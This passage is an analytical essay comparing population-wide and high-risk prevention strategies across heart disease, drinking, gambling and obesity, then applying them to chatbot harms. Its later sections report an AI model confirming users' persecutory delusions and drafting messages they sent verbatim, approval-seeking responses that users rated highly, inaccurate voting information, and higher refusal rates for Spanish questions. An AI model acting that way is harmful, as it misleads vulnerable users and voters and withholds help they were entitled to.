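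The same calculation applies to a company deciding whether to restrict what its chatbot tells users about medicines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the restriction halves a user's risk of a serious dosing mistake, but one user in 100,000 comes to serious harm for lack of good advice. The threshold is then 1 in 100,000 divided by 0.5, or 2 in 100,000, and the company should restrict answers for users whose risk is higher than that. If it cannot tell which users those are, it has to restrict everyone or no one, depending on whether their average risk is above the threshold.

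### Cost, reach and shared causes

Six conditions decide which strategy prevents more harm:

- how concentrated the harm is among the people at highest risk
- how accurately anyone can identify those people in advance
- how much harm the measure does
- how much it costs per person
- how many of the intended people it reaches
- whether anyone can change a shared cause and so move the whole risk distribution

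The threshold rule can also include cost. Let c be the cost of treating one person, and v the amount a health service is willing to pay to prevent one case. The money could have prevented c/v cases elsewhere, so the threshold rises to (h + c/v)/e. If a treatment costs £10 and the service will pay £20,000 to prevent a case, c/v is 50 per 100,000, which raises the threshold as much as 50 serious side effects per 100,000 people would. This is a reason to carry out population strategies through laws and product standards, which do not require individual appointments.

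A high-risk strategy also includes the cost of finding the high-risk group. *Implementing a Risk-Stratified National Breast Screening Programme in the United Kingdom* (Wright, Hilton and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of assessing one woman's risk at £7.40 and the cost of a mammogram at about £40. To find one woman in the top tenth, the health service has to assess ten, which costs £74, although a single assessment can guide many years of screening. Assessment errors also lowered the ranking of the most intensive risk-based plan, which came first of six in the paper's simulation when predictions were perfect but fifth when they were not.

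Sometimes the budget is too small to treat everyone above the threshold. If treatment costs the same for everyone, it is then best to treat the people at highest risk first. Gail considered a case where there was only enough money to give mammograms to half of all women. Choosing the women at random would save 50% of the lives that screening everyone would save. Choosing them with the risk calculator would save 63%, and adding seven genetic markers would raise this to 67%. Even a weak prediction was useful, but Gail assumed that assessing a woman's risk would cost only 2% as much as a mammogram.

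A group at very high risk can be too small to make much difference, as with Rose's oldest mothers. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population due to reductions in smoking* (Mannan, 2020) compares prisoners with people recently diagnosed with or treated for mental illness. About 74% of Australian prisoners smoked, but they were only 0.19% of the population, so they made up roughly 1% of the country's smokers. The second group had a much lower smoking rate, 26%, but made up 17.5% of adults and roughly three in ten smokers, so a programme for them could prevent far more disease.

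Even a large high-risk group may be hard to reach. The British screening figures that Wright and colleagues used suggest that 62.5% of women attend their first mammogram and only about a fifth of those who miss it attend the next. If a programme reached 62.5% of the top tenth, cutting their risk by 30% would prevent about 7% of all cases when s is 1, instead of 12%. The 10% cut for everyone would then prevent more.

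A population strategy may do least for the people in most danger, whereas the calculations above assume that it lowers everybody's risk by the same proportion. If a measure cut risk by 10% for everyone except the tenth of people at highest risk, it would prevent only about 6% of cases when s is 1. Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Empirical design of population health strategies accounting for the distribution of population health risks*, found signs of such a difference among 824 men in Japanese cities. Men with university degrees ate more fruit and vegetables than men with little education. Differences in income, social contacts and knowledge about health explained only 20–40% of this gap. The rest came from differences in how these factors were related to diet in the two groups, and from causes the survey had not measured. The results suggested that raising the less educated men's incomes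 might even widen the gap, but the study analysed survey answers and did not test the effect of raising incomes.

Some population measures have helped the people at highest risk the most. Mannan reports that from 1997 to 2005, a period of strong tobacco control in Australia, smoking among teenagers aged 12 to 15 fell fastest in the poorest groups. A chatbot company would have to find out whether its own measures work the same way. A new default might protect most users but do little for those who spend hours a day with the chatbot, and the company could not detect this from a fall in the average number of harmful conversations.

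## What happened when the two strategies were compared in public health?

Most of the evidence on Rose's two strategies comes from heart disease. Researchers cannot easily run a trial that gives some countries drugs for high-risk patients and other countries a healthier diet, so they have mostly relied on models that combine drug trial results with long-term records of who fell ill. Their results differ, largely because researchers made different assumptions about how far a whole population's habits can change and how many patients take their tablets.

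### Drugs for high-risk people or lower cholesterol for everyone

Emberson, Whincup and colleagues (2004), in *Evaluating the impact of population and high-risk strategies*, estimated what each strategy could have done for middle-aged British men. According to a risk score from the Framingham Study, 6% of the men had at least a 30% chance of a major cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack, within ten years. Giving these men aspirin, a statin (a drug that lowers cholesterol) and two kinds of blood pressure drug would have prevented at most 11% of major cardiovascular disease. Lowering the threshold to a 20% chance would have put 26% of the men on the drugs and prevented 34%. Reducing the men's average cholesterol and blood pressure by 10% each could have prevented 45%.

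The drugs prevented less disease per person treated as the treatment threshold fell. In the top 6%, treating each 1% of men prevented nearly 2% of the disease. In the next 20%, treating each 1% prevented only slightly over 1%.

The 45% estimate includes a correction for regression dilution. Blood pressure varies from day to day, so some men with a high reading have a normal long-term average. This makes high blood pressure look less dangerous than it is, so the correction raises the estimated benefit of lowering blood pressure. But the estimate covers only the effect of a 10% fall, not how a government could bring one about.

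In *Revisiting Rose* (2006), Manuel, Lim and colleagues argued that Rose had compared the population strategy with an approach that had since become outdated. In Rose's time, doctors typically gave cholesterol-lowering drugs to people whose cholesterol was high. Newer guidelines combined age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and other factors into one estimate of risk. Manuel and colleagues used measurements from 6,760 Canadian adults to estimate how many deaths from coronary heart disease each approach would prevent among Canadians aged 20 to 74.

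| Strategy | Share of people covered | Deaths prevented over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% lower cholesterol for everyone | 100% | 5,160 |
| Statins for people with high cholesterol | 11.1% | 15,500 |
| Statins for people at high overall risk | 12.9% | 35,800 |

The two statin programmes covered almost the same number of people, but the one with better prediction prevented more than twice as many deaths. About two thirds of the people it selected did not have high cholesterol, so the older approach would have missed them.

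The statin figures assume that every patient takes the tablets. Manuel and colleagues calculated that if only 16% did, the programme for people at high overall risk would prevent no more deaths than the 2% fall in cholesterol. They took the 2% from a ten-year project that tracked heart disease in 21 countries, and thought a 10% fall was optimistic. They also objected that Emberson and colleagues had left out people who already had heart disease, who accounted for 35% of the predicted deaths in Canada.

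Simon Capewell and Hilary Graham argued for the population strategy in *Will Cardiovascular Disease Prevention Widen Health Inequalities?* They pointed out that cholesterol had fallen by 10–18% in some populations, and that barely half of patients keep taking preventive drugs long term. A population strategy also reduces how many people later need drugs, which the Canadian model ignored. By their account, treating the quarter of British people above a 20% risk would cut cardiovascular deaths by about 17% with normal adherence, while reducing cholesterol and smoking across the country by 5% would cut them by about 26%.

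Much of this dispute is about how far cholesterol would fall and how many patients would take their statins. If the deaths prevented in the Canadian model rise in proportion to both, and half the patients take their statins, the high-risk programme would prevent 17,900 deaths. A fall in cholesterol of about 7% would prevent as many. Manuel and colleagues assumed a fall of 2%, while Capewell and Graham cited 10–18%, so the same model can favour either strategy.

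Capewell also debated the question with Rod Jackson, of the University of Auckland, in the *British Medical Journal*. bpac, a New Zealand organisation that advises doctors on prescribing, summarised the exchange. Jackson pointed out that about 6% of people have already had a cardiovascular event, and that they have a third to a half of all cardiac events. Aspirin, statins and blood pressure drugs could prevent at least two thirds of these. On those figures, treating 6% of the population would prevent 22% to 33% of all events. This is an unusually favourable case for the high-risk strategy, because doctors do not need a screening programme to find people who have already had a heart attack.

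### What side effects do to the comparison

A simulation tested how much side effects matter, using a population of more than 100 million Americans aged 30 or over with no history of cardiovascular disease.

| Strategy | Cardiovascular events prevented over five years |
|---|---|
| Mild measure for everyone, such as a public health campaign | 0.75 million |
| Treatment for the quarter with the highest LDL ("bad") cholesterol | 0.79 million |
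| Treatment for the quarter at highest overall risk | 1.56 million |
| Moderate treatment for everyone | 1.87 million |

Treating everyone prevented the most cardiovascular events, but doctors had to treat 62 people to prevent one event, compared with 19 when they targeted people by overall risk. These figures imply that doctors would treat about 116 million people under the first strategy and about 30 million under the second. The extra 86 million treatments would prevent about 310,000 more events. If one in 280 people treated had a side effect as serious as a cardiovascular event, the advantage of treating everyone would disappear. Targeting was only modestly less efficient when the risk predictions were less accurate.

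Capewell and Graham thought the simulation was too favourable to drugs, because it estimated an effect on deaths three times as large as earlier publications had. Even if the totals are too high, side effects would still count most heavily against the strategy that treats the most people.

### What newer models add

A more recent British model shows that the same risk score can work well for one group and badly for another. *Prioritising cardiovascular disease risk assessment to high risk individuals* used the records of 119,137 people to model a population of 50,000 men and 50,000 women aged 40 to 69. People counted as high-risk if a standard score gave them at least a 10% chance of a cardiovascular event within ten years. This threshold would identify 76% of the men who went on to have an event, but only 49% of the women. Among the men who had an event, it would identify 98% of those aged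 60 to 69 but only 19% of those aged 40 to 49.

Age probably explains much of this difference, because it raises the score so much that most older men pass the threshold. A high-risk strategy then treats nearly all older men, as a population strategy would, and misses most of the younger men who will fall ill. Doctors would have to screen 93 men or 279 women to prevent one event. If only half of those invited came, they would have to invite 185 men or 559 women.

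Statins also show the trade-off between preventing many events and treating few people. *Population Impact & Efficiency* compared risk thresholds for prescribing statins to Americans without heart disease. It found that treating everyone in this group would prevent 8.3% of cardiovascular events, with 48 people treated for each event prevented. Treating only those with a ten-year risk above 7.5% would prevent 4.4%, with 21 treated for each. Raising the threshold to 15% would prevent only 1.6%, with 16 treated for each.

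*Absolute risk-based versus individualized benefit approaches for determining statin eligibility* found a similar pattern in a model of 325 million Chinese adults. Treating the 50.3 million with a risk of at least 10% would prevent 2.16 million events over ten years, or one for every 23 people. Lowering the threshold to 7.5% would add 28.6 million people and prevent another 0.88 million events, or one for every 33 people added.

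*The High-benefit Approach* argues that doctors should look for the people who would benefit most, who are not always the people at highest risk. For statins in China, selecting people by expected benefit would prevent 2.19 million events among 49.2 million people, almost the same as selecting them by risk. If a drug cuts everyone's risk by a similar proportion, those at highest risk also gain the most. The distinction matters more for treatments that work well in some patients and badly in others.

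None of these newer models tests a change in food, tobacco or other shared causes. *Population-wide impact of a pragmatic program to identify and manage individuals* notes that randomised trials have produced much more evidence for high-risk strategies, partly because it is easier to collect from high-risk people. A model can therefore use a well-tested estimate of a drug's effect, but its estimate for a population measure is often less certain.

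### Which strategy brought heart deaths down?

Deaths from coronary heart disease have fallen in many rich countries since the 1970s. Ahmadi and Lanphear (2022), in *The impact of clinical and population strategies on coronary heart disease mortality*, combined 22 studies of the reasons for the fall, covering about 500 million people. They credited 48% of it to the population strategy and 42% to the clinical strategy, their name for medical treatment. The other 9% was unexplained. They concluded that the results supported Rose.

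All 22 studies used a model called IMPACT to estimate how many deaths each treatment or change in a risk factor prevented. For a treatment, the model multiplies the number of patients by the share who received it, their usual death rate and the treatment's effect in trials. For a risk factor such as cholesterol, it multiplies the fall in the average level by the effect of cholesterol on deaths and by the number of deaths in the first year.

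This method does not quite compare Rose's strategies. Ahmadi and Lanphear credited the population strategy with falls in smoking, cholesterol and blood pressure, whatever had caused them. That included cases where a doctor persuaded a high-risk patient to stop smoking, as Rose's team did with London civil servants. The clinical side included emergency drugs that dissolve blood clots, which save people who are already ill. The 48% and 42% are therefore the contributions of lower risk factors and medical treatment.

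The share credited to risk factors also varied widely around the average, from 19% in Barbados to 73% in Iceland. I², a standard measure of disagreement between studies, was 100%, which means that chance explained practically none of the variation. In the paper's table, risk factors had the larger share in 14 studies and treatment in eight, although the figures in its text are 15 and seven.

Two of the studies covered England and Wales in different periods. From 1981 to 2000, changes in risk factors accounted for 53% of the fall in deaths and treatment for 38%. From 2000 to 2007, the shares were 34% and 52%. A strategy that prevented most deaths in the past may not prevent most in the next decade, since treatments improve and people have already made some of the easier changes in their habits.

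Because every study used IMPACT, a mistake in the model could affect all of them. Ahmadi and Lanphear thought the model understated the benefits of the population strategy because it left out lead and air pollution, both of which had fallen over the same period. They also argued that governments spend too little on population measures, given that about 95% of American health spending goes to medical care and only 4% to preventing disease. However, the studies did not measure the cost of the changes in risk factors, so they do not show which strategy would prevent more deaths per additional dollar.

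Finland is the best-known example of a deliberate population strategy. In 1971 it launched a project in North Karelia to reduce smoking, cholesterol and blood pressure across the whole community. The government extended the project to the rest of the country after five years. Between 1982 and 1997, Finland's death rate from coronary heart disease fell by 63%. The study of Finland in Ahmadi and Lanphear's table attributes 53% of this fall to changes in risk factors and 26% to treatment.

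North Karelia shows that a whole country's habits can change a lot, which weakens the case for assuming a 2% fall in cholesterol. It is less useful for measuring how much of the change the project caused, because once the rest of Finland had joined, researchers could no longer compare North Karelia with regions without the project.

The review *Twenty years on from the introduction of the high risk strategy* reports that the worldwide fall in cardiovascular death rates has flattened, and that rates have risen since 2010 in many places, including parts of the rich world. It attributes these trends to poor risk prediction and poor control of risk factors. Countries were using both strategies, so the trends alone cannot show which was at fault.

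### Who gains when prevention works?

Prevention can reduce disease overall and still widen the health gap between rich and poor. Capewell and Graham argued that high-risk screening typically widens this gap. A patient has to attend the screening, obtain a prescription and take tablets for years, and each step is easier for people with more money and education. They reported that women who attended breast screening in Britain were more likely to come from affluent areas. In a German programme that relied on advice from professionals and the media, high cholesterol became less common only in the higher social groups.

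Capewell and Graham adopted a distinction from McLaren and colleagues, who argued in 2010 that Rose's population strategy need not increase inequality. "Agentic" measures depend on individuals changing their behaviour and maintaining the change, while "structural" measures change the conditions around them. A national advertising campaign about diet addresses everyone, but it is agentic, so people with more resources may gain the most. Halving the salt in bread is structural and helps even people who never see a campaign.

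After the United States added folic acid to cereals, the difference in blood folate levels between social groups fell by 67%. After Scotland banned smoking in public places, hospital admissions for heart attacks and related conditions fell by 14% among smokers and 21% among people who had never smoked. The fall was similar across social groups.

Whether such an intervention reduces inequality depends partly on how we measure inequality. Suppose that 20 in every 1,000 poor people and 10 in every 1,000 rich people die of heart disease, and an intervention cuts both rates by 10%. The rates fall to 18 and 9. The gap has narrowed from 10 deaths per 1,000 to 9, but poor people are still twice as likely to die of heart disease.

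Larger changes could narrow the gap in deaths between rich and poor much more. Capewell and Graham cite an estimate that lowering blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar for all men might cut it by about 70%. But the estimate assumed that cholesterol would fall by 2 mmol/l, which is 40% of the middle Canadian value in Manuel and colleagues' survey. Structural measures have limits too. Ontario restricted smoking in workplaces and public places, but 34% of adults without a secondary education still smoked, compared with 11% of those with a bachelor's degree.

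The two strategies can also work together. In Norsjö, Sweden, doctors screened and advised individual patients while grocery stores improved their food labels. The predicted risk of dying from cardiovascular disease fell by 36%, compared with 1% in a control community, and less privileged people benefited more. This suggests that screening doesn't have to widen inequality if people's surroundings also change, although the figures are for predicted risk rather than actual deaths.

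The difference between agentic and structural measures applies to chatbots. A warning to check medical answers helps users with the time and knowledge to do so, while making the answers more accurate by default helps other users too.

### Which drinkers are the high-risk group?

Heart disease researchers agree on counting deaths, but with alcohol the answer depends more on which harms researchers count and whom they call high-risk. *Drinking patterns and the distribution of alcohol-related harms in Ireland* (O'Dwyer, Mongan and colleagues, 2019) analysed a national survey of 4,338 drinkers. The survey covered eight harms from a person's own drinking, including money trouble, fights, accidents and damage to health. The study defined a binge as at least 60 grams of alcohol on one occasion, or about three pints of beer.

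| Group | Share of drinkers | Share of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent on alcohol | 6.9% | 27.4% |
| Not dependent, binge at least monthly | 31.5% | 34.7% |
| Not dependent, binge less often | 30.6% | 24.0% |
| No binges in the past year | 31.0% | 13.9% |

If only dependent drinkers count as high-risk, other drinkers account for nearly three quarters of the harms. If the high-risk group also includes everyone who binges at least monthly, it accounts for 62% of the harms, but it also contains 38% of all drinkers. Few health services could counsel that many people individually, so a measure such as a minimum price for alcohol may still be more practical.

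Some researchers call this pattern a "second-order" prevention paradox. Much of the harm comes from occasional heavy drinking by people who do not usually drink much, so the occasion may be a better target than the person. A bar that refuses to serve drunk customers reduces the danger that evening without having to identify high-risk drinkers.

The Irish survey probably understated the harm among dependent drinkers. It gave one point for a harm that happened once and two points for a harm that happened more than once, so someone who had been in ten fights scored the same as someone who had been in two. Repeated harms were much more common among dependent drinkers: 46% of them had damaged their finances more than once in the past year, compared with 2% of people who never binged. Surveys also tend to miss the heaviest drinkers, and the drinking reported in this one accounted for only 39% of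 recorded alcohol sales.

The results also differ between countries and harms. O'Dwyer and colleagues cite an American study in which the roughly 10% of people who were dependent on alcohol accounted for 57% of drink-driving incidents. They suggest that Ireland is different because binge drinking is so common there among people who are not dependent.

### How bad does a harm have to be?

Gambling researchers have had a more basic argument about what to count as harm. In 2016 Matthew Browne and colleagues reported that low-risk gamblers in the Australian state of Victoria bore more of the total harm than problem gamblers did. They classified people using the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a questionnaire about gambling behaviour and its consequences, and measured harm with a checklist of 72 items.

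In *Prevention paradox logic and problem gambling*, Delfabbro and King (2017) doubted this conclusion. They argued that studies had defined harm too broadly, misclassified some gamblers as low-risk, and used yes-or-no questions that understated how often problem gamblers suffered each harm. Delfabbro, King and Georgiou (2022) added that many of the harms low-risk gamblers report are opportunity costs, meaning time or money they could have used for something else. For example, someone who spends £10 on a lottery ticket has £10 less for other things, just as they would if they had bought a cinema ticket.

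Browne, Rawat and colleagues (2021) write in *The Evolution of Gambling-Related Harm Measurement* that their critics' central worry is that a low enough threshold can always confirm the prevention paradox. The table below shows why, using rates from two Australian surveys that their review cites. To simplify the arithmetic, it assumes 99 non-problem gamblers for every problem gambler and leaves out the groups in between.

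| What counts as harm | Rate among non-problem gamblers | Rate among problem gamblers | Problem gamblers' share of those harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any harm on a ten-item list | 4.3% | 100% | 19% |
| Arguments at home over gambling | 0.9% | 44.7% | 33% |
| Separation or divorce | 0.3% | 21.5% | 42% |

Problem gamblers make up a larger share of the people harmed as the harm becomes more serious. If harm were defined so broadly that it included every gambler, their share would be only 1%, the same as their share of the population. A finding that most harm occurs among low-risk people therefore means little until we know how serious the harm is.

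In *The dangers of conflating gambling-related harm with disordered gambling*, Browne and Rockloff (2017) replied that researchers should not divide people into harmed and unharmed. In their method, researchers ask gamblers, experts and members of the public how much a set of harms reduces someone's quality of life. Respondents can answer "none at all", so a trivial harm should receive little or no weight. Researchers then multiply the average loss in each group by the number of people in it.

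In Victoria, this gave a loss of 0.44 for a problem gambler, 0.29 for a moderate-risk gambler and 0.13 for a low-risk gambler, on a scale from 1 (ideal health) to 0 (a life not worth living). One problem gambler therefore loses about as much as 3.4 low-risk gamblers combined. Because low-risk gamblers are far more numerous, they can still account for the largest share of the total harm. Browne and colleagues cite another study that used differences in wellbeing to attribute 46% of the harm to low-risk gamblers, 39% to moderate-risk gamblers and 15% to problem gamblers.

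These totals are sensitive to small errors in the loss assigned to each low-risk gambler, because researchers multiply it by so many people. If the true loss were half as large, low-risk gamblers' share of the harm in the wellbeing study would fall from 46% to about 30%. Problem gamblers' share would rise only to about 20%, so most of the harm would still be outside that group. But if the high-risk group also included moderate-risk gamblers, it would account for 54% of the harm even before this adjustment.

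Browne and colleagues defended counting mild harms with evidence from a large survey in Victoria. People who reported such harms, including reduced savings, had lower wellbeing and more distress, while gamblers who reported no harm were much like non-gamblers. This makes it harder to dismiss the mild harms as opportunity costs. But gambling may not have caused all of the difference, since some of these people may also have had other troubles, such as alcohol abuse. Browne and Rockloff also acknowledged that nobody had yet subtracted the benefits of gambling from the harms.

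Results are mixed for more serious harms. When researchers in New South Wales counted 21 moderate to severe harms, problem gamblers had about half of them. In Finland, most financial, emotional and work-related harms occurred among people with less severe problems controlling their gambling, but most damage to health and relationships occurred among those with more severe problems. The systematic review *Is there a health inequality in gambling related harms?* also found that lower-risk groups had most of the harm, while the most severe harm was usually among problem gamblers.

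*National burden of gambling in Japan* found that non-risk and low-risk gamblers made up more than 60% of those who reported harm, but the most common harms included reduced savings and less money for leisure. As with older results, this supports a population strategy only if these losses matter enough to justify restricting everyone.

Anyone who counts AI harms also has to decide which harms to include. If every wrong chatbot answer counts, ordinary users will suffer most of the harm because there are so many of them. If only deaths and psychiatric emergencies count, vulnerable users may suffer a much larger share.

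### Do whole populations move together?

Rose expected risk to rise or fall across a whole population together. He and a colleague studied 52 populations in 32 countries and found that populations with higher average blood pressure had more people with dangerously high blood pressure. If the whole distribution moves, lowering the average should also help the people at highest risk. In *The Idea of Uniform Change*, Razak, Davey Smith and Subramanian questioned whether this assumption should remain central to the population strategy.

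Body weight is the main counterexample. Researchers usually measure it with the body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. *Change in the Body Mass Index Distribution for Women* compared surveys from 37 low- and middle-income countries. As average BMI rose, the thinnest women gained very little weight and the heaviest gained much more. The distribution widened, so obesity increased considerably while underweight fell only a little.

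An invented example shows how much the width of a distribution matters. Suppose BMI follows a bell curve with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 4. About 11% of people are then obese (a BMI of 30 or more) and 5% are underweight (below 18.5). If everyone's BMI rises by 1, obesity increases to 16% and underweight falls to 3%. But if the average rises by the same amount and the standard deviation grows to 5, obesity increases to 21% and underweight to 7%.

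A correlation between average body mass index (BMI) and the number of obese people can also be misleading, because obese people themselves raise the average. *Correlation between mean body mass index in the population and prevalence* tested this in 26 Brazilian state capitals. Cities with a higher average BMI had more obesity, but when the researchers left obese people out of the average, the correlation was weak or absent among men and only moderate among women.

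Penman and Johnson (2006), in *The Changing Shape of the Body Mass Index Distribution Curve*, thought the population strategy might not be the best way to prevent adult obesity. A larger analysis, *Heterogeneous contributions of change in population distribution of body mass index* (2021), gave Rose more support. It used 2,896 studies with 187 million participants and found that changes in average BMI explained much of the change in underweight and obesity between 1985 and 2016. They explained less of the change in severe obesity, so Rose's assumption was least reliable for the people in most danger.

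A widening distribution can also be a reason to use both strategies. *The statistical mechanics of human weight change* modelled weight as fluctuating over time, with larger fluctuations at higher BMI. In this model, a rise in the average exposes the whole population to larger fluctuations, which supports measures for everyone. Heavy people have the largest fluctuations, which is also a reason to help them directly, for instance by discouraging repeated dieting and weight regain.

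Most of this research describes how weight increased and doesn't test what happens when a government tries to reduce it. Norway's gambling policy provides a more direct test. In 2006, Norway banned slot machines from accepting banknotes, because banknotes had made it easy to gamble large amounts quickly. *Gambling consumption and harm*, a systematic review, reports that young people then gambled less often, with falls among light, moderate and heavy gamblers. In this case, changing the machines for everyone also changed the behaviour of the heaviest gamblers.

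## How large are AI's widespread small harms?

More than a billion people use AI, so even a very rare problem can affect a lot of people. If one user in 10,000 has a serious problem, that is 100,000 people per billion users. To interpret such a rate, we need to know whether it is a share of users, conversations, messages or answers. Studies of chatbots differ in which of these they count, and the same problem can have very different rates as a result.

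### Users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations that explicitly indicated suicidal planning or intent, and another 0.15% seemed unusually attached to the chatbot. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at over 800 million. At 800 million users, those rates correspond to about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and about 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. Some people belong to more than one group, so adding these figures would overcount them.

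Only 0.01% of ChatGPT messages showed signs of psychosis or mania, a seventh of the share of users who did, because people in crisis also ask ChatGPT about other things. The weekly rate is consistent with a yearly total of anywhere from 560,000 people, if the same people showed these signs every week, to about 29 million, if they were different people each week. OpenAI also warned that small changes in how it detects such rare conversations could change its estimates considerably.

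These figures estimate how many people in a vulnerable state used ChatGPT, but they don't show whether the chatbot caused their distress. People had psychosis and suicidal thoughts long before chatbots existed, and some may turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell. To measure the harm, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who don't use chatbots.

If chatbots raised the chance of showing signs of psychosis or mania by a hypothetical 10%, they would account for about 51,000 of the 560,000 cases, and the other 509,000 would have happened anyway. If chatbots prevented more cases than they caused, there would have been more than 560,000 without them. The 560,000 figure is still useful because it shows how many vulnerable people a bad answer could reach.

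### Conversations that undermine users' judgement

Sharma and McCain, who work at the AI company Anthropic, and two outside researchers came closer to measuring harm by examining what Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, told people. They used an AI classifier to rate whether 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. In some of the worst conversations, Claude repeatedly confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them. In others, it wrote entire romantic messages, which users seemed to send word for word.

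Sharma and colleagues found a severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of these. The rate may differ for other chatbots, partly because people use them for different things.

The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, or 48,000 and 18,000 a day at the same scale. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never return to say so. But some users may have held their false beliefs before talking to Claude, and a single transcript rarely shows what happened to the user afterwards.

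Classification errors matter a lot when the outcome is this rare. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. If 1% of all conversations were moderate and the classifier wrongly rated 5% of those as severe, these mistakes would make up 0.05% of all conversations, or about two thirds of those it rated as severe. It could also rate severe conversations as moderate.

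The risk was concentrated in certain subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. Anthropic could therefore focus its safeguards on the riskier subjects without identifying vulnerable users. Alcohol researchers similarly proposed targeting occasions of heavy drinking instead of heavy drinkers.

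Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion. A company that trains its chatbot to win users' approval could therefore make the problem worse, and customers' complaints may do little to correct it. Such conversations became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was a change in Claude, in how much people trusted it, or in who sent feedback.

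### Wrong answers about voting

Wrong answers about elections are easier to identify because researchers can check answers against the official rules. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools before the US midterm elections in November 2026. Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned the test. The researchers took common questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and collected more than 150,000 answers by late October.

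In an October sample, 13.9% of chatbots' answers about how to vote were inaccurate or out of date. The errors in 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that Claude overstated how long users had to register in a Michigan district.

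The error rate varied widely by chatbot. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four, and ChatGPT one time in ten. Claude and Copilot produced three quarters of the clear errors across all the questions in the sample, so the errors were far more concentrated than Montreal's pedestrian injuries. Halving these two chatbots' errors would remove about 37% of the clear errors, far more than cutting the errors of all seven chatbots by 10%.

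But these are shares of test answers, and voters do not use the seven products equally. If most voters who ask a chatbot use ChatGPT, the average error rate they encounter will be closer to 10%, and fixing Claude and Copilot will help fewer of them. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that Anthropic also objected to the test, saying that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had obtained comparable results through the ordinary website.

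Other tests produced higher rates. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports that nearly a third of answers in one study were incomplete or outdated. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that when Forum AI tested four chatbots, nearly 36% of their answers about elections had at least one factual error. When Forum AI also counted bias and poor choice of sources, 90% of the answers failed. As in the gambling dispute, the total depends on how serious a problem must be before researchers count it.

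None of these rates measures how many people lost their vote. Suppose a million people ask chatbots how to vote and 5.9% of them, or 59,000, get a misleading answer. If one in ten of those people relies on the answer without checking it, and one in five of that group fails to vote as a result, about 1,200 people lose their vote. The last two fractions are invented, but they show how there could be 50 times as many misleading answers as lost votes.

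A chatbot can make fewer errors by refusing to answer, but then it doesn't help the user. Gardner reports that 32% of Spanish questions about voting produced a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Counting only wrong answers would miss this harm to Spanish speakers.

### Better answers for everyone or detection of users in crisis?

OpenAI has used both of Rose's strategies to protect users in distress. Its population measure was an update to GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model, announced in October 2025. With help from more than 170 clinicians, OpenAI had trained the model to recognise distress, avoid agreeing with delusions and direct people to professional help.

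The next table shows the effects that OpenAI reported. An "undesired" answer did not fully meet OpenAI's guidelines. The second and last columns compare the update with the previous version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o.

| Subject | Fall in undesired answers in real use | Fall in undesired answers, as judged by clinicians | Acceptable answers in a hard automated test |
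|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% before, 92% after |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% before, 91% after |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | About 80% | 42% | 50% before, 97% after |

The size of the improvement depends on the test. For psychosis and mania, undesired answers in the automated test fell from 73% to 8%, an 89% reduction, but clinicians found a reduction of only 39% compared with GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built its new automated tests on emotional reliance and mental health around cases its existing models handled badly, so the tests' error rates do not represent normal use. The answers were also hard to judge, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

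The 65% reduction in real use is the most relevant figure, but OpenAI's announcement does not give the original rate. If 10% of answers in these conversations were undesired before the update, 3.5% were undesired afterwards. If the original rate was 1%, it fell to 0.35%, and the update prevented a tenth as many bad answers. OpenAI also measured whether the answers met its own guidelines, which does not show whether fewer users were harmed.

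The targeted approach is to detect users in crisis and treat them differently. OpenAI also did this, by redirecting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Detecting these users is difficult for the same reason that screening for a rare disease is. OpenAI notes in a footnote that if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

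The table below applies a hypothetical detector to 800 million users. The detector correctly flags 90% of the people it should and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The crisis column uses OpenAI's 0.07% figure for psychosis and mania, and the other column assumes that 10% of users are under 18.

| | Users in crisis | Users under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of such users | 560,000 | 80 million |
| Correctly flagged | 504,000 | 72 million |
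| Missed | 56,000 | 8 million |
| Wrongly flagged | 8.0 million | 7.2 million |
| Share of flags that are correct | 6% | 91% |

The same detector is correct for 91% of the users it flags as under 18 but only 6% of those it flags as in crisis, because crises are much rarer. Age is therefore easier to target, though it is only a rough guide to who is in crisis.

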